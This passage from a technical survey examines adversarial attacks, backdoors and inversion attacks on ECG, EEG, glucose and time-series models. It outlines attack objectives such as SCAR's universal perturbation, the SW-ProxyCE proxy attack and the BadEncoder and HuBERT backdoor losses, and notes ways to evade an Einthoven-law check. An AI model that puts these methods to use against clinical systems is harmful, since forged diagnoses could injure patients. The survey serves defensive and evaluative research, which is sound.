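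Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, attacked a 12-lead residual network trained on PTB-XL. Its F1 score dropped from 0.796 to 0.532 and its AUROC from 0.919 to 0.687. When they applied the network unchanged to a Chinese dataset, its F1 score was 0.546 before the attack and 0.392 after it. An attack can therefore add to the loss from a change of hospital, which here lowered the F1 score about as much as the attack did on the original data.

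All of these targets were supervised networks, so the results do not establish how an ECG foundation model would respond. They also do not establish whether smoothness is enough to make a trace plausible. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) uses the Gaussian kernels to create training examples, but warns that direct changes to a raw ECG often produce waveforms that a heart would not generate. In a twelve-lead ECG, the kernels smooth each lead over time but do not keep the leads consistent with one another. A smooth change to lead III without a matching change in leads I and II breaks Einthoven's law, which could be detected by subtracting lead I from lead II and comparing the result with lead III.

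## Attacks built from physiological rules

Einthoven's law is a domain constraint, a relation that every genuine input of a given kind obeys. A defender can use the law to reject altered ECGs, but an attacker who knows it can search only among changes that satisfy it.

### Whether constraints protect a model

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data on network traffic, websites and patients, where the constraints are easy to write down. In network records, for example, certain flags can occur only in TCP connections. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned such rules from one dataset of network attacks and one of phishing websites. Their algorithm starts with every rule of a simple form and deletes any rule that a genuine record breaks. It kept 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for the phishing data.

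They then attacked classifiers with PGD, which does not enforce the rules, and up to 82% of the altered records broke at least one. They used a solver to try to repair the invalid records by changing up to a fifth of each record's features, which restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because records that the solver could not repair (about 40% in the phishing data) counted as correctly classified. This scoring is fair for a system that rejects impossible records. But an ECG file can hold any voltages, so a rule protects an ECG classifier only if software or a person checks that recordings follow it.

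*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the same first author, reached the opposite conclusion. Its attack enforces the rules during the search. If the attack changes a connection's service to one that only TCP supports, it also switches the protocol to TCP and clears any features that TCP does not allow. It succeeded more than 95% of the time, and about half the time when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features. The paper also presents universal perturbations that obey the rules.

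Both papers used the same network dataset. The 2020 rules were simpler, and the 2020 classifiers had 41 features to attack instead of 11, so the attacker had more options. The design of the attack also matters. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues tried a second attack that changed a single feature at a time, and the solver could repair nearly all of its invalid records.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, show how much the design can matter. Their gradient attack maximises

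L(θ, x, y) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ),

where L is the classifier's loss and each penalty is zero if the record x satisfies rule ωᵢ and grows as x moves further from satisfying it. An earlier attack with the same kind of penalty lowered one phishing classifier's accuracy only from 93.6% to 91.9%. The new attack also repairs the record after every step and adjusts its step size, and it lowered the accuracy to 10.9%.

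Strict rules can still stop some attacks. On botnet data with 360 rules, the gradient attack did not lower the accuracy of any of five networks. A slower, gradient-free search cut one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero but had no effect on two others. On survival records from intensive care, the gradient attack lowered one network's accuracy on the attacked class from 79.7% to 10.2%, but another's only from 77.6% to 65.1%.

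Pretraining did not prevent such attacks on the same kind of intensive-care data. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two foundation models with a combination of the gradient attack and the slower search. The share of the attacked class that the models recognised fell from 70.7% to 30.8% for one and from 75.5% to 30.5% for the other. These models process tables of features and are not directly connected to foundation models for waveforms.

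Ignoring the rules can also mislead developers who test their own systems. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) found that a standard, unconstrained attack changed 81.8% of a network-intrusion classifier's decisions, but only 0.12% once they discounted unrealistic records. A constrained attack, designed to produce valid records, changed 89.2%. The classifier's worst-case robustness score, out of 100 (higher is more robust), was 73 under unconstrained attacks and 13 under constrained ones. A developer who used only standard attacks and discounted the invalid results could therefore mistake a vulnerable model for a robust one.

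Constraints thus protect a model against attackers who ignore them, but much less reliably against those who build them into the search. The similarly titled *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) concludes that an attacker needs to know the relations between features but not the model's architecture or training data. For the ECG, an attacker can find many of those relations in cardiology textbooks.

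### One perturbation for every patient

Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, built an ECG attack around physiological limits. They searched for a universal perturbation v that raises the average loss over many patients:

max over v of E[ L(f(x + v), y) ], with v inside the limits.

The perturbation may reach 0.1 mV in the limb leads and V1, and 0.2 mV in leads V2 to V6. Its frequencies must stay below 15 Hz, and a smoothing window of 25 samples (50 ms) rounds off abrupt changes. Jia and Liao argue that the usual limit of about 0.01 mV is too small for a universal attack, because heartbeats vary so much between people. They also expect cardiologists to dismiss fast jitter as an artefact. SCAR therefore makes visible changes that are supposed to look like disease. (*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* pursues plausible waveforms in another way, by perturbing the encoded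 form of an ECG.)

The frequency limit removes most of the attacker's freedom. A ten-second lead sampled at 500 Hz has 5,000 values, but about 2 × 15 × 10 = 300 numbers can describe it if it contains nothing above 15 Hz. Twelve leads then have 3,600 free numbers instead of 60,000. For a linear classifier, the most damaging smooth change can still move the score about √3,600 = 60 times as far as a typical random smooth change of the same size, compared with about 245 times for changes without the frequency limit.

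### Filtering during the search or afterwards

At each step, SCAR computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to v, smooths it and then updates the perturbation:

g′ = K ⊛ F(g),

v ← Π( v + α · g′ / ‖g′‖ ).

F is a low-pass filter with a 15 Hz cutoff, K is a Gaussian smoothing kernel, and ⊛ is convolution. Π clips each value to the limit for its lead. Jia and Liao describe this as projecting the gradient onto the set of smooth signals. In 2019, Han and colleagues also smoothed perturbations during the search, but they made a separate one for each recording.

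The baseline is a universal version of DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest path across a classifier's decision boundary. It has the same limits as SCAR but filters the perturbation only after the search.

For a linear classifier, it would hardly matter whether an attack smooths each step or only the sum of the steps. The gradient is the same everywhere, so apart from the effect of clipping, both methods give a perturbation of the same shape. In a neural network, the gradient changes with the signal. An unfiltered search may add sharp features early on and then compute later gradients for a signal that contains them. Once the final filter removes those features, the later steps may no longer help the attack. Filtering at every step avoids most of this problem.

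The table shows fooling rates, the percentage of recordings on which the attack changed the network's decision. The source network is the one Jia and Liao used to compute the perturbation.

| Data and network | DeepFool, filtered afterwards | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, source convolutional network | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| PTB-XL, ResNet | 16.6 | 58.1 |
| PTB-XL, hybrid of convolutional network and transformer | 34.8 | 31.0 |
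| CPSC2018, convolutional network | 25.3 | 29.2 |
| Chapman, convolutional network | 31.1 | 35.4 |

On the source network, filtering after the search worked almost as well as filtering during it. SCAR had a large advantage only in the transfer to the ResNet, and it did worse than the baseline on the hybrid. Jia and Liao do not report how much the rates vary between runs, so the differences of two to four points may be due to chance. The two attacks also use different search methods, so isolating the effect of timing would require running the same search twice and changing only the timing of the filter.

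The success rate on the source network is uncertain. Jia and Liao chose the 0.2 mV limit after testing values from 0.02 to 0.6 mV in leads V2 to V6, and they report a success rate above 90% at 0.2 mV in those tests. In their main results, they report 82.5% at the same limit and do not explain the difference.

Any smooth disturbance of this size would probably change some decisions, since simple slow drift badly affected a plain ECG network in the tests on TRACE. Jia and Liao report no control with random smooth perturbations, but another of their results is a rough substitute. A SCAR perturbation computed on the Chapman data changed only 8.4% of decisions on CPSC2018, compared with 29.2% for the one computed on PTB-XL. The search on PTB-XL therefore probably found something more damaging than an arbitrary smooth wave.

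All these targets were task-specific networks. Jia and Liao did not attack an ECG foundation model.

### Whether the attack forges a heart attack

SCAR has no target class, yet 90.2% of its successful attacks led to a diagnosis of myocardial infarction (heart attack). The baseline's errors were spread over several classes. Jia and Liao conclude that the perturbation creates a false ST elevation because this is the easiest way to raise the loss, and show an example in which the ST segment rises.

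The limits are large enough to allow this. SCAR's limit equals the clinical threshold for ST elevation (0.1 mV) in the limb leads and V1, falls within the higher threshold range for V2 and V3, and is twice the threshold in V4 to V6.

The measured change can exceed the amplitude limits because doctors measure the ST segment against the baseline just before the QRS complex. If a perturbation lowers that baseline by 0.2 mV and raises the ST segment by 0.2 mV, the measured elevation is 0.4 mV. In the limb leads, the same method gives 0.2 mV. The frequency limit also allows this shift, since a 5 Hz wave can rise from its lowest to its highest point in 100 ms, about the duration of a QRS complex.

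It is less clear that false ST elevation explains most of the diagnoses. SCAR adds the same perturbation to every recording, and Jia and Liao describe no step that aligns it with the heartbeat. Suppose it contains bumps one second apart that fall on a patient's ST segments at 60 beats per minute. At 75 beats per minute, the beats are 0.8 seconds apart, so if the first bump falls on an ST segment, the second arrives 200 ms too late and the third 400 ms too late. The perturbation would then raise different parts of different beats.

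The class labels raise another doubt, because the usual five-class version of PTB-XL has a separate class for ST and T-wave changes. If the source network used those classes, a false ST elevation could have led it to predict ST and T-wave changes as easily as myocardial infarction. Jia and Liao do not report the ST level in every lead before and after the attack. These measurements would show how often SCAR creates the elevation.

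### Adversarial example or forged record

Jia and Liao designed SCAR to mislead doctors as well as classifiers, which conflicts with the requirement that an adversarial example leave the correct diagnosis unchanged. If a competent cardiologist would see a heart attack in the altered trace, a classifier that labels it a heart attack has classified the trace correctly. The diagnosis is wrong for the patient, whose heart has not changed, but the error comes from the altered trace. The fooling rate would then partly measure how well the network recognises ST elevation.

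The harm to the patient may be the same, but the attacks need different defenses. Developers can train a network to ignore changes that leave the diagnosis intact. If they train it to classify a trace as normal despite a convincing ST elevation, it may learn to miss real heart attacks. Jia and Liao still recommend using SCAR examples as training data. A hospital would do better to counter forged records by protecting the file from tampering or recording a second ECG.

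Which description fits SCAR depends on how doctors read its traces, and the paper gives few details about this. It states that cardiologists confirmed that changes below 0.2 mV in the chest leads resembled plausible disease and left no visible artefacts. It does not report how many cardiologists took part, how many traces they read, what they were asked or how often they agreed. Without a comparison like the one Han and colleagues ran with two clinicians, it is unknown how many of SCAR's traces doctors would read as unchanged, as a heart attack or as suspicious.

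Jia and Liao also report that lowering the frequency limit to 5 Hz makes the altered signal visually indistinguishable from the original. They give no fooling rates for this version and no results from human readers. A 5 Hz limit would still allow the swing that produces a false ST elevation, so low frequency alone does not make a change medically harmless.

Software could catch some of these forgeries without a doctor by checking Einthoven's law, under which lead III equals lead II minus lead I. SCAR limits each lead separately, so leads I, II and III may each change by 0.1 mV, which could produce a mismatch of up to 0.3 mV. PTB-XL stores voltages in steps of 0.001 mV, so much smaller mismatches are detectable. An attacker could avoid the check by perturbing only leads I and II and calculating the other four limb leads from them. The attacker could still perturb the chest leads independently,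 and SCAR's limits are mostly wider there.

### Glucose readings within physiological limits

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a network that forecasts blood glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. Apps can use such forecasts to recommend insulin doses. The attacker wants the network to predict high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low, which could lead to a fatal insulin overdose.

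The maker of the commercial app under study does not disclose its algorithm, so the team used a published recurrent network instead. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes, whose sensors gave a reading about every five minutes for eight weeks. The attacker could alter the sensor readings sent over Bluetooth and see other inputs, such as meals and insulin doses, but did not know the network's structure or parameters. The team tested the attack on recorded data and relied on earlier work to show that an attacker could intercept the Bluetooth link.

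A search tool altered the glucose readings but kept them between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The upper limit is the highest reading in the dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the patients.

| True glucose level | Attack with fasting limits | Attack with after-meal limits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
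| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

The lower limits of 125 and 180 mg/dL are also the thresholds for high glucose. They ensure that a sensor could produce every altered reading, but they also force each one into the high range. A true value of 70 mg/dL must rise by at least 55 mg/dL in the fasting attack and 110 mg/dL in the after-meal attack. A good forecaster that receives a run of high readings should usually predict high glucose, so this attack is close to simply forging the input. The success rates mainly measure how strongly each patient's forecast depends on recent sensor readings.

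Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients were harder to attack because their models had been trained on richer histories and were more robust. The study's limits leave out an important physiological rule, how fast glucose can change. A jump from 70 to 180 mg/dL between two readings would satisfy the limits, but a simple rate-of-change check could flag it.

### Sensitivity to slow changes

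An attack restricted to low frequencies may lose little of its strength if classifiers are most sensitive to slow changes. In *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, a thesis from the University of Texas at Arlington, Tiwari tested ECG arrhythmia classification and EEG seizure detection against FGSM, PGD and attacks confined to chosen frequency bands. Changes between 0 and 5 Hz lowered performance the most for both signals, and an analysis of the networks' gradients pointed to similar frequencies. Rarer classes were more vulnerable than common ones.

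Protecting the 5 to 20 Hz band, which Tiwari associates with the QRS complex, made the ECG models significantly more robust. But the EEG models remained highly sensitive to the slowest brain waves even under strict frequency limits. SCAR's 15 Hz limit still lets an attacker alter the entire band of slow brain waves that is most sensitive, as well as much of the QRS band.

Averaging inside the networks may contribute to this pattern. Averaging a sine wave of frequency f over a time T multiplies its height by

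|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|.

Averaging a signal over 100 ms preserves 86% of the amplitude of a 3 Hz wave but only 13% of that of a 25 Hz wave. A network that averages neighbouring samples would therefore respond more to slow changes than to fast ones, even if the slow changes had no medical meaning.

However, slow changes often have a medical meaning. On an ECG, the ST segment and much of the T wave lie in the frequency range most useful to SCAR. Filtering out everything below 5 Hz would block many attacks, but it would also remove the evidence needed to diagnose a heart attack.

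Foundation models may be more or less sensitive to slow changes than task-specific networks. In the tests on TRACE, ECGFounder resisted slow drift much better than the plain network, but an attacker could do more damage by choosing the shape and timing of a slow perturbation.

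## Attacks through a shared pretrained encoder

A hospital that builds a classifier on a public foundation model can keep the classifier secret, but anyone can download the model's encoder. Private classifiers at many other hospitals may use the same encoder, so an attacker who finds a weakness in it might be able to attack all of these classifiers without access to them.

Suppose a developer freezes the encoder f and trains a linear head. The score for class c is w_c · f(x) + b_c, and its gradient with respect to the signal x is

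∇ₓ score_c = J(x)ᵀ w_c,

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the encoder's outputs with respect to every value in the signal. Anyone with the public encoder can compute J(x) exactly, so the attacker lacks only the head's weights w_c. After fine-tuning, the attacker's J(x) is only an approximation.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker for image encoders. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) appear to have run the first such test on EEG foundation models. Their attacker has the public encoder and a few labelled recordings for the same task, never queries the private model, and can alter a digital recording before that model receives it.

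### A stand-in for the private head

The attack replaces the unknown head with averages of labelled signals. It starts by passing K reference signals from each of C classes through the encoder, which gives a vector hᵢ for each. Vectors from the same class can differ widely, partly because people and recording sessions differ. To measure this variation, the attack subtracts the class mean μ from each vector:

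rᵢ = hᵢ − μ(yᵢ).

A singular value decomposition of these differences gives the directions vⱼ in which they vary and the variance λⱼ along each. A few references cannot pin down these variances well, and dividing by one that is too small would exaggerate its direction. The attack therefore pulls each variance towards their average λ̄, a step called shrinkage:

λ̃ⱼ = (1 − ρ) λⱼ + ρ λ̄, with ρ = 0.4.

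It then subtracts the mean of all the reference vectors, h̄, and rescales each direction:

zⱼ = vⱼ · (h − h̄) / √λ̃ⱼ.

The average rescaled vector of class c is its prototype, p_c. For a signal x, the score s_c(x) is the cosine of the angle between its rescaled vector and p_c. The loss is the usual one for classification, with these scores in place of the head's:

L(x, y) = −log [ exp(s_y(x)) / Σ_c exp(s_c(x)) ].

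Finally, the attack computes the gradient of L through the public encoder and takes one FGSM step, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). This requires the signal's correct label y, which an attacker would often know.

Suppose an encoder turns each signal into two numbers. Class A averages (1, 1) and class B averages (−1, −1). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The average variance is 5, and shrinking toward it changes 9 to 7.4 and 1 to 2.6. Dividing the class averages by the square roots of these new variances gives the prototypes (0.37, 0.62) and (−0.37, −0.62).

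Suppose a signal from class A has the vector (−2, 1.5). Without rescaling, its cosine with the class A prototype is −0.14, which wrongly puts it in class B, because the highly variable first number dominates. After rescaling, the cosine is 0.36 and the signal falls in class A. The score for class A drops fastest when the vector moves in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). Moving it one unit gives (−2.6, 0.7), and the rescaled cosine falls to −0.11, so the nearest prototype is now B. A real attack changes the signal rather than the vector, and uses the encoder's gradient to find changes that push the vector in this direction.

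### Results on EEG models

Cong and colleagues attacked private models built on three general EEG encoders (LaBraM, CBraMod and Neuro-GPT) and on MIRepNet, an encoder pretrained specifically for motor imagery. The motor imagery task was to identify whether a person was imagining moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue, using data from nine people. For the general encoders, the researchers also tested the attacks on emotion recognition in 15 people watching film clips and seizure detection in 23 patients.

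The team adapted each encoder by linear probing and by fine-tuning. They tested the models on people absent from the training data and, separately, on further recordings from people in the training data. The attack used 20 references per class and a budget of 0.1 standard deviations. If every value moves by that amount, the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power, an SNR of 20 dB. The noise in the EEG benchmark by Širca and colleagues, at −5 dB, had about 300 times as much power relative to the signal.

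Across the 36 combinations with general encoders, the attack lowered mean balanced accuracy from 60.4% to 37.5%, a loss of 22.9 percentage points. An older task-agnostic attack, which pushes a signal's vector away from its original position without regard to classes, lowered it by only 5.9 points. Under the newer attack, models adapted by linear probing lost 31.8 points on average, and fine-tuned models lost 14.0. This fits the gradient formula, since the attacker's copy of the encoder is exact only with linear probing.

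Under attack, some models did much worse than guessing. A seizure detector with a frozen Neuro-GPT encoder fell from 65.4% to 7.2% on new patients, where guessing would score 50%. Scores can fall below chance because the attack uses the correct label to push each signal towards a wrong label.

However, many of the private models performed poorly even before any attack. The seizure detectors scored only 54% to 68% on new patients. The table shows the four models built on general encoders that scored above 80%. All four were fine-tuned and tested on people who were also in the training data. The figures are balanced accuracy in per cent.

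| Task and encoder | Clean | Gaussian noise | Task-agnostic attack | SW-ProxyCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, CBraMod | 87.0 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 72.5 |
| Emotion, LaBraM | 86.0 | 71.2 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| Seizures, Neuro-GPT | 85.5 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 63.4 |
| Seizures, CBraMod | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 77.4 |

The losses range from 4 to 41 points, so an average is a poor guide to the risk to a particular system. The LaBraM emotion model seems fragile in general, because it lost 15 points to random noise alone and adding the prototypes to the task-agnostic attack made almost no difference. The Neuro-GPT seizure detector is a clearer case of a weakness that only a task-aware attack exposes, because noise had no effect on it and the task-agnostic attack had very little.

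### What the attacker needs

The models' scores fell further when more references were used. In motor-imagery tests on new people, they fell by 2 to 19 points with one reference per class (too few for any rescaling), and by averages of 20.1 points with twenty per class and 30.3 with a hundred.

In these tests, the references came from the same dataset as the private model's training data but did not overlap with it. A real attacker might have only recordings made elsewhere, so Cong and colleagues repeated the attack with references from one person in a different motor-imagery dataset. The models still lost 16.7 points on average, compared with 20.1 in the original tests. The gap would probably be wider with equal numbers of references, because the outside set had 74 per class instead of 20.

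Rescaling contributes less than the method's name suggests. Prototypes built from the raw vectors lowered the models' performance by 13.7 points on average, compared with 20.1 for the full method. Setting ρ to 1 gives every direction the same scale, so the method only subtracts the mean and drops the directions in which the references do not vary. This version lowered performance by 17.8 points, achieving about two-thirds of the full method's gain over the raw vectors. Rescaling without shrinkage (ρ = 0) did no better than the raw vectors, at 13.6 points.

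Replacing the single FGSM step with PGD, a stronger optimiser, lowered mean accuracy under attack only from 37.5% to 34.4%, and a few fine-tuned models were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. The extra steps improve the attack on the stand-in but don't necessarily improve it on the private model. With the perturbation budget halved to 0.05 standard deviations, the attack still lowered the models' accuracy by 15.6 points.

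### The encoder with the narrowest prior

Models built on MIRepNet lost 44 to 60 points. Cong and colleagues suggest that pretraining for one kind of task may preserve more structure relevant to it, which would make the prototypes more informative. If so, a narrow domain prior would make an encoder easier to attack.

MIRepNet was tested only on motor imagery, so its loss should be compared with the general encoders' average loss on the motor-imagery data, which was 28.2 points. Their average of 22.9 points covers all three tasks. The table gives each encoder's loss in percentage points.

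| Adaptation and test | LaBraM | Neuro-GPT | CBraMod | MIRepNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing, new people | 24.4 | 25.7 | 31.9 | 44.1 |
| Linear probing, same people | 52.2 | 40.5 | 48.8 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, new people | 15.3 | 16.3 | 6.8 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning, same people | 45.2 | 24.2 | 7.3 | 59.9 |

MIRepNet lost the most accuracy in three of the four rows. The exception was linear probing on the same people, where LaBraM and CBraMod lost more. MIRepNet also had the highest clean accuracy in every row, so it had more to lose. It lost more after fine-tuning than under linear probing, whereas the general encoders lost less.

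Another result counts against Cong and colleagues' explanation that more informative prototypes make MIRepNet more vulnerable. The task-agnostic attack uses no prototypes, yet it also hurt MIRepNet the most in all four settings, with an average loss of 27 points compared with 5 for the general encoders. MIRepNet seems to be more sensitive to small, well-chosen changes of any kind.

The preprocessing may be partly responsible. The general encoders received the 22 recorded channels with frequencies up to 38 Hz. For MIRepNet, the team kept only 8 to 30 Hz, aligned the recordings statistically and interpolated the 22 channels to 45. An attacker can therefore change 45,000 values in MIRepNet's input, compared with 17,600 for LaBraM and CBraMod.

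The budget also applies to the input after filtering and interpolation. A perturbation could therefore contain frequencies that the filter would have removed, or patterns across the 45 channels that no recording from 22 electrodes could produce. Neither would have appeared in MIRepNet's training data. An attacker who altered the original recording would need a perturbation that survived both steps, and might do less damage.

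The effect of a narrow prior is still unknown because the evidence comes from only one specialised encoder and one dataset. A fair test would pretrain the same architecture twice, once on motor imagery alone and once on mixed EEG, with the same preprocessing.

### Forecasting models and ECG foundation models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six general models that forecast series such as electricity use, weather and sales. None of the tasks involved ECG or EEG. They attacked the models directly and did not test whether the attacks transfer to private versions. They measured the increase in forecasting error divided by the error before the attack. Across the eight datasets, the average of this ratio under PGD ranged from about 15 to 49 for TimesFM, which has 200 million parameters, and from 0.06 to 1.5 for UniTS.

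Zhang and colleagues attribute UniTS's resistance to its pretraining on several kinds of task, but the models differ in many other ways. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable to PGD, though TimesFM was an exception. Model size had no consistent effect under attacks that only query the model.

A weak attack can make a model look robust, as happened with TimeMoE, which sends each input through a selection of its subnetworks. PGD raised its error by at most 81% on any dataset, but a simpler black-box attack raised it more on all eight without access to the gradient. The routing between subnetworks probably makes the gradient less useful for finding damaging perturbations. If the series are on a standardised scale, the budgets in these tests, 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input, were also much larger than the one for EEG.

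There appears to be no published attack that alters an ECG to mislead ECG-FM, ECGFounder or HuBERT-ECG. The nearest work is the universal attack by Jia and Liao, which targeted networks trained for one task. The lack of published attacks does not show that these models are safe, because an attacker could get much of what SW-ProxyCE needs. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) lists ECG-FM among the models with open weights, and PTB-XL alone contains thousands of labelled ECGs that an attacker could use as references.

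The EEG figures still aren't enough to predict how the attack would perform on ECG. One ECG can have several diagnoses at once, so the attack's loss function would need to change. *ECG foundation models for cardiovascular screening* recommends full fine-tuning to adapt ECG-FM, and fine-tuning more than halved the average performance drop of the general EEG encoders. On an ECG lead with a standard deviation of 0.2 mV, the same relative budget would be 0.02 mV, a fifth of the ST criterion. But SW-ProxyCE doesn't keep its changes smooth or the limb leads consistent, so a doctor or a check of Einthoven's law might expose them.

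### Backdoors planted before release

A public encoder also lets an attacker act before anyone has built a classifier. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and later activates by adding a trigger, such as a particular small pattern, to an input. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, planted the first one in a self-supervised image encoder. Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the altered one, x an unlabelled image, t the trigger and r an example of the class that the attacker wants. In outline, the attack trains f′ to maximise

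sim(f′(x + t), f′(r)) + λ₁ sim(f′(r), f(r)) + λ₂ sim(f′(x), f(x)),

where sim measures how similar two vectors are and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term gives any image with the trigger a vector like that of the chosen class. The second keeps the example's own vector where it was, so that a new head will still learn to put it in that class. The third preserves the vectors of ordinary images, so the encoder passes normal tests.

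The attacker needs no access to the victim's data or training. In one experiment, a traffic-sign classifier built on the altered encoder assigned 99% of images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. In most cases, the backdoor changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

Wang, Nepal and colleagues had already tried the idea on ECGs in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020), using small supervised networks that classify heartbeats. The victim copies the early layers of a pretrained network and trains the rest. When a short waveform was added as the trigger, a one-dimensional network classified 91% to 98% of abnormal beats as normal, while its accuracy on unaltered beats stayed at about 91%. All the beats came from one database, so the experiment did not test the attack on data from a new hospital.

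Such a backdoor can survive a developer's own training. Wang and colleagues tested a second network, which reads each beat as an image, after pruning it (removing rarely used connections) and fine-tuning it. The attack's success rate was 38% if the attacker had not prepared for these steps and 93% if the attacker had chosen connections likely to survive them. These networks are much smaller than current foundation models.

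An attacker can use knowledge of artefacts to choose a trigger. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) used a train of narrow pulses that resembles common electrical interference. An attacker could add these pulses while the EEG is being recorded, without knowing when a trial starts. The attacker planted the backdoor in supervised models by adding a small number of altered recordings to their training data.

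Poisoned data can also reach a victim indirectly. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a review of brain-computer interface security, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor hidden in a public EEG dataset that takes effect only after someone adapts a model to a new user. They regard public checkpoints such as LaBraM's as a growing risk that nobody has yet addressed.

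The most relevant recent evidence for ECG encoders comes from speech, because HuBERT-ECG and ECG-FM borrow their training methods from the speech models HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) planted a backdoor in HuBERT that is triggered by ordinary sounds, such as a siren. They trained the encoder to produce the same fixed vector at an intermediate layer whenever the trigger is present, regardless of the other sounds in the recording. This is a deliberate form of excessive invariance, and it harms any task the encoder is later used for.

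The attack needed neither HuBERT's original training data nor knowledge of the victim's task. One training pass through about 115 hours of other speech was enough to implant the backdoor. A speech recogniser built on the altered encoder got 11.5% of words wrong on normal recordings, almost the same as with the clean encoder, and 99.9% wrong when the siren was present. When one loudspeaker played the speech and another played the siren, the error rate was 83%, compared with 25% for the clean encoder. The backdoor reduced performance on all nine tasks tested, although extensive fine-tuning of the whole network could weaken it.

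A similar attack on an ECG encoder might use a brief burst of interference as the trigger, but no one appears to have published a test of this. Fine-tuning may not reliably protect against backdoors either. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor for image encoders that stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the model, so a check of the downloaded encoder could miss it. The attacker must anticipate what kind of task the victim will fine-tune the model for.

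Small learned prompts that users share can also carry an attack. In *BAPLE++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied medical image models that match images to text, where users can share such prompts and leave the encoder unchanged. A malicious prompt combined with faint noise in the image can activate a backdoor, and some of these prompts also worked on a different model. MERL similarly diagnoses ECGs by comparing them with text, so it might be vulnerable to the same attack if its users shared learned prompts.

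### Recovering ECGs from their vectors

Some services keep the encoder private and return only a vector for each ECG. *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can reconstruct the recording from this vector. The method, SHINE, sends a limited number of ECGs to the service and uses the returned vectors to train a mapper, a network that imitates the encoder. It then uses the mapper to produce vectors for many more ECGs, and trains an inverter on these ECG-vector pairs to turn a vector back into a waveform.

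SHINE was trained on PTB-XL and tested on CPSC2018, with ECGFounder, MERL, ECGFM-KED and ST-MEM as the target encoders. In the best reported case, SHINE used 1,000 queries to ST-MEM to reconstruct ECGs, and a disease classifier's AUROC on the reconstructions was 99.6% of its AUROC on the originals. This figure does not measure waveform accuracy or patient identification.

This attack compromises privacy rather than making a model give a wrong diagnosis. Domain priors probably affect how much information it can recover. ST-MEM's reconstruction objective trains its encoder to keep waveform detail, whereas an encoder that discards absolute voltage would leak less information about voltage.

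Because the mapper is an approximate copy of a private encoder, an attacker might be able to compute adversarial examples on it. Keeping the encoder's weights secret would then not prevent an attack like SW-ProxyCE. Nobody appears to have tried this.

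## Defences and what they cost

Keeping a classifier secret gives it only limited protection, so developers also try to make the model harder to fool, or try to detect altered recordings before the model processes them. The ECG classifiers in the tests described here were all ordinary supervised networks, not foundation models.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it. The objective is

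min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε.

The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the change δ that raises the loss L most. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower that loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD on each batch before updating the parameters. ECG studies usually average the loss over the altered and original recordings, so that the network also learns from the originals.

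Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, which makes training slow. Wu and colleagues put the total at 3 to 30 times the usual computation. Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, needed 12 hours instead of 2 to train a 12-lead network with 20 PGD steps. With 100 steps, each network would have taken 60 hours, and finding the best settings would have taken 660 hours. However, the extra computation is needed only once, during training, and the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

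The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy varies widely. In Wiedeman and Wang's 12-lead tests, the training cut an ensemble's clean accuracy from 80.3% to 58.4% and raised accuracy at the smallest PGD budget only from 33.0% to 40.4%. On single-lead recordings, clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that their networks were too small to learn both the ordinary task and the robust one from 12-lead signals.

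Ma and Liang used the same 12-lead dataset, and clean accuracy rose from about 80% to 83% when they trained against perturbations of up to 1% of each lead's peak. Their test set had only 450 recordings, so the rise may be chance, but there was no sign of a large loss. Training with limits of 5% and 10%, however, reduced clean accuracy significantly. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on how large an attack the developer wants to resist.

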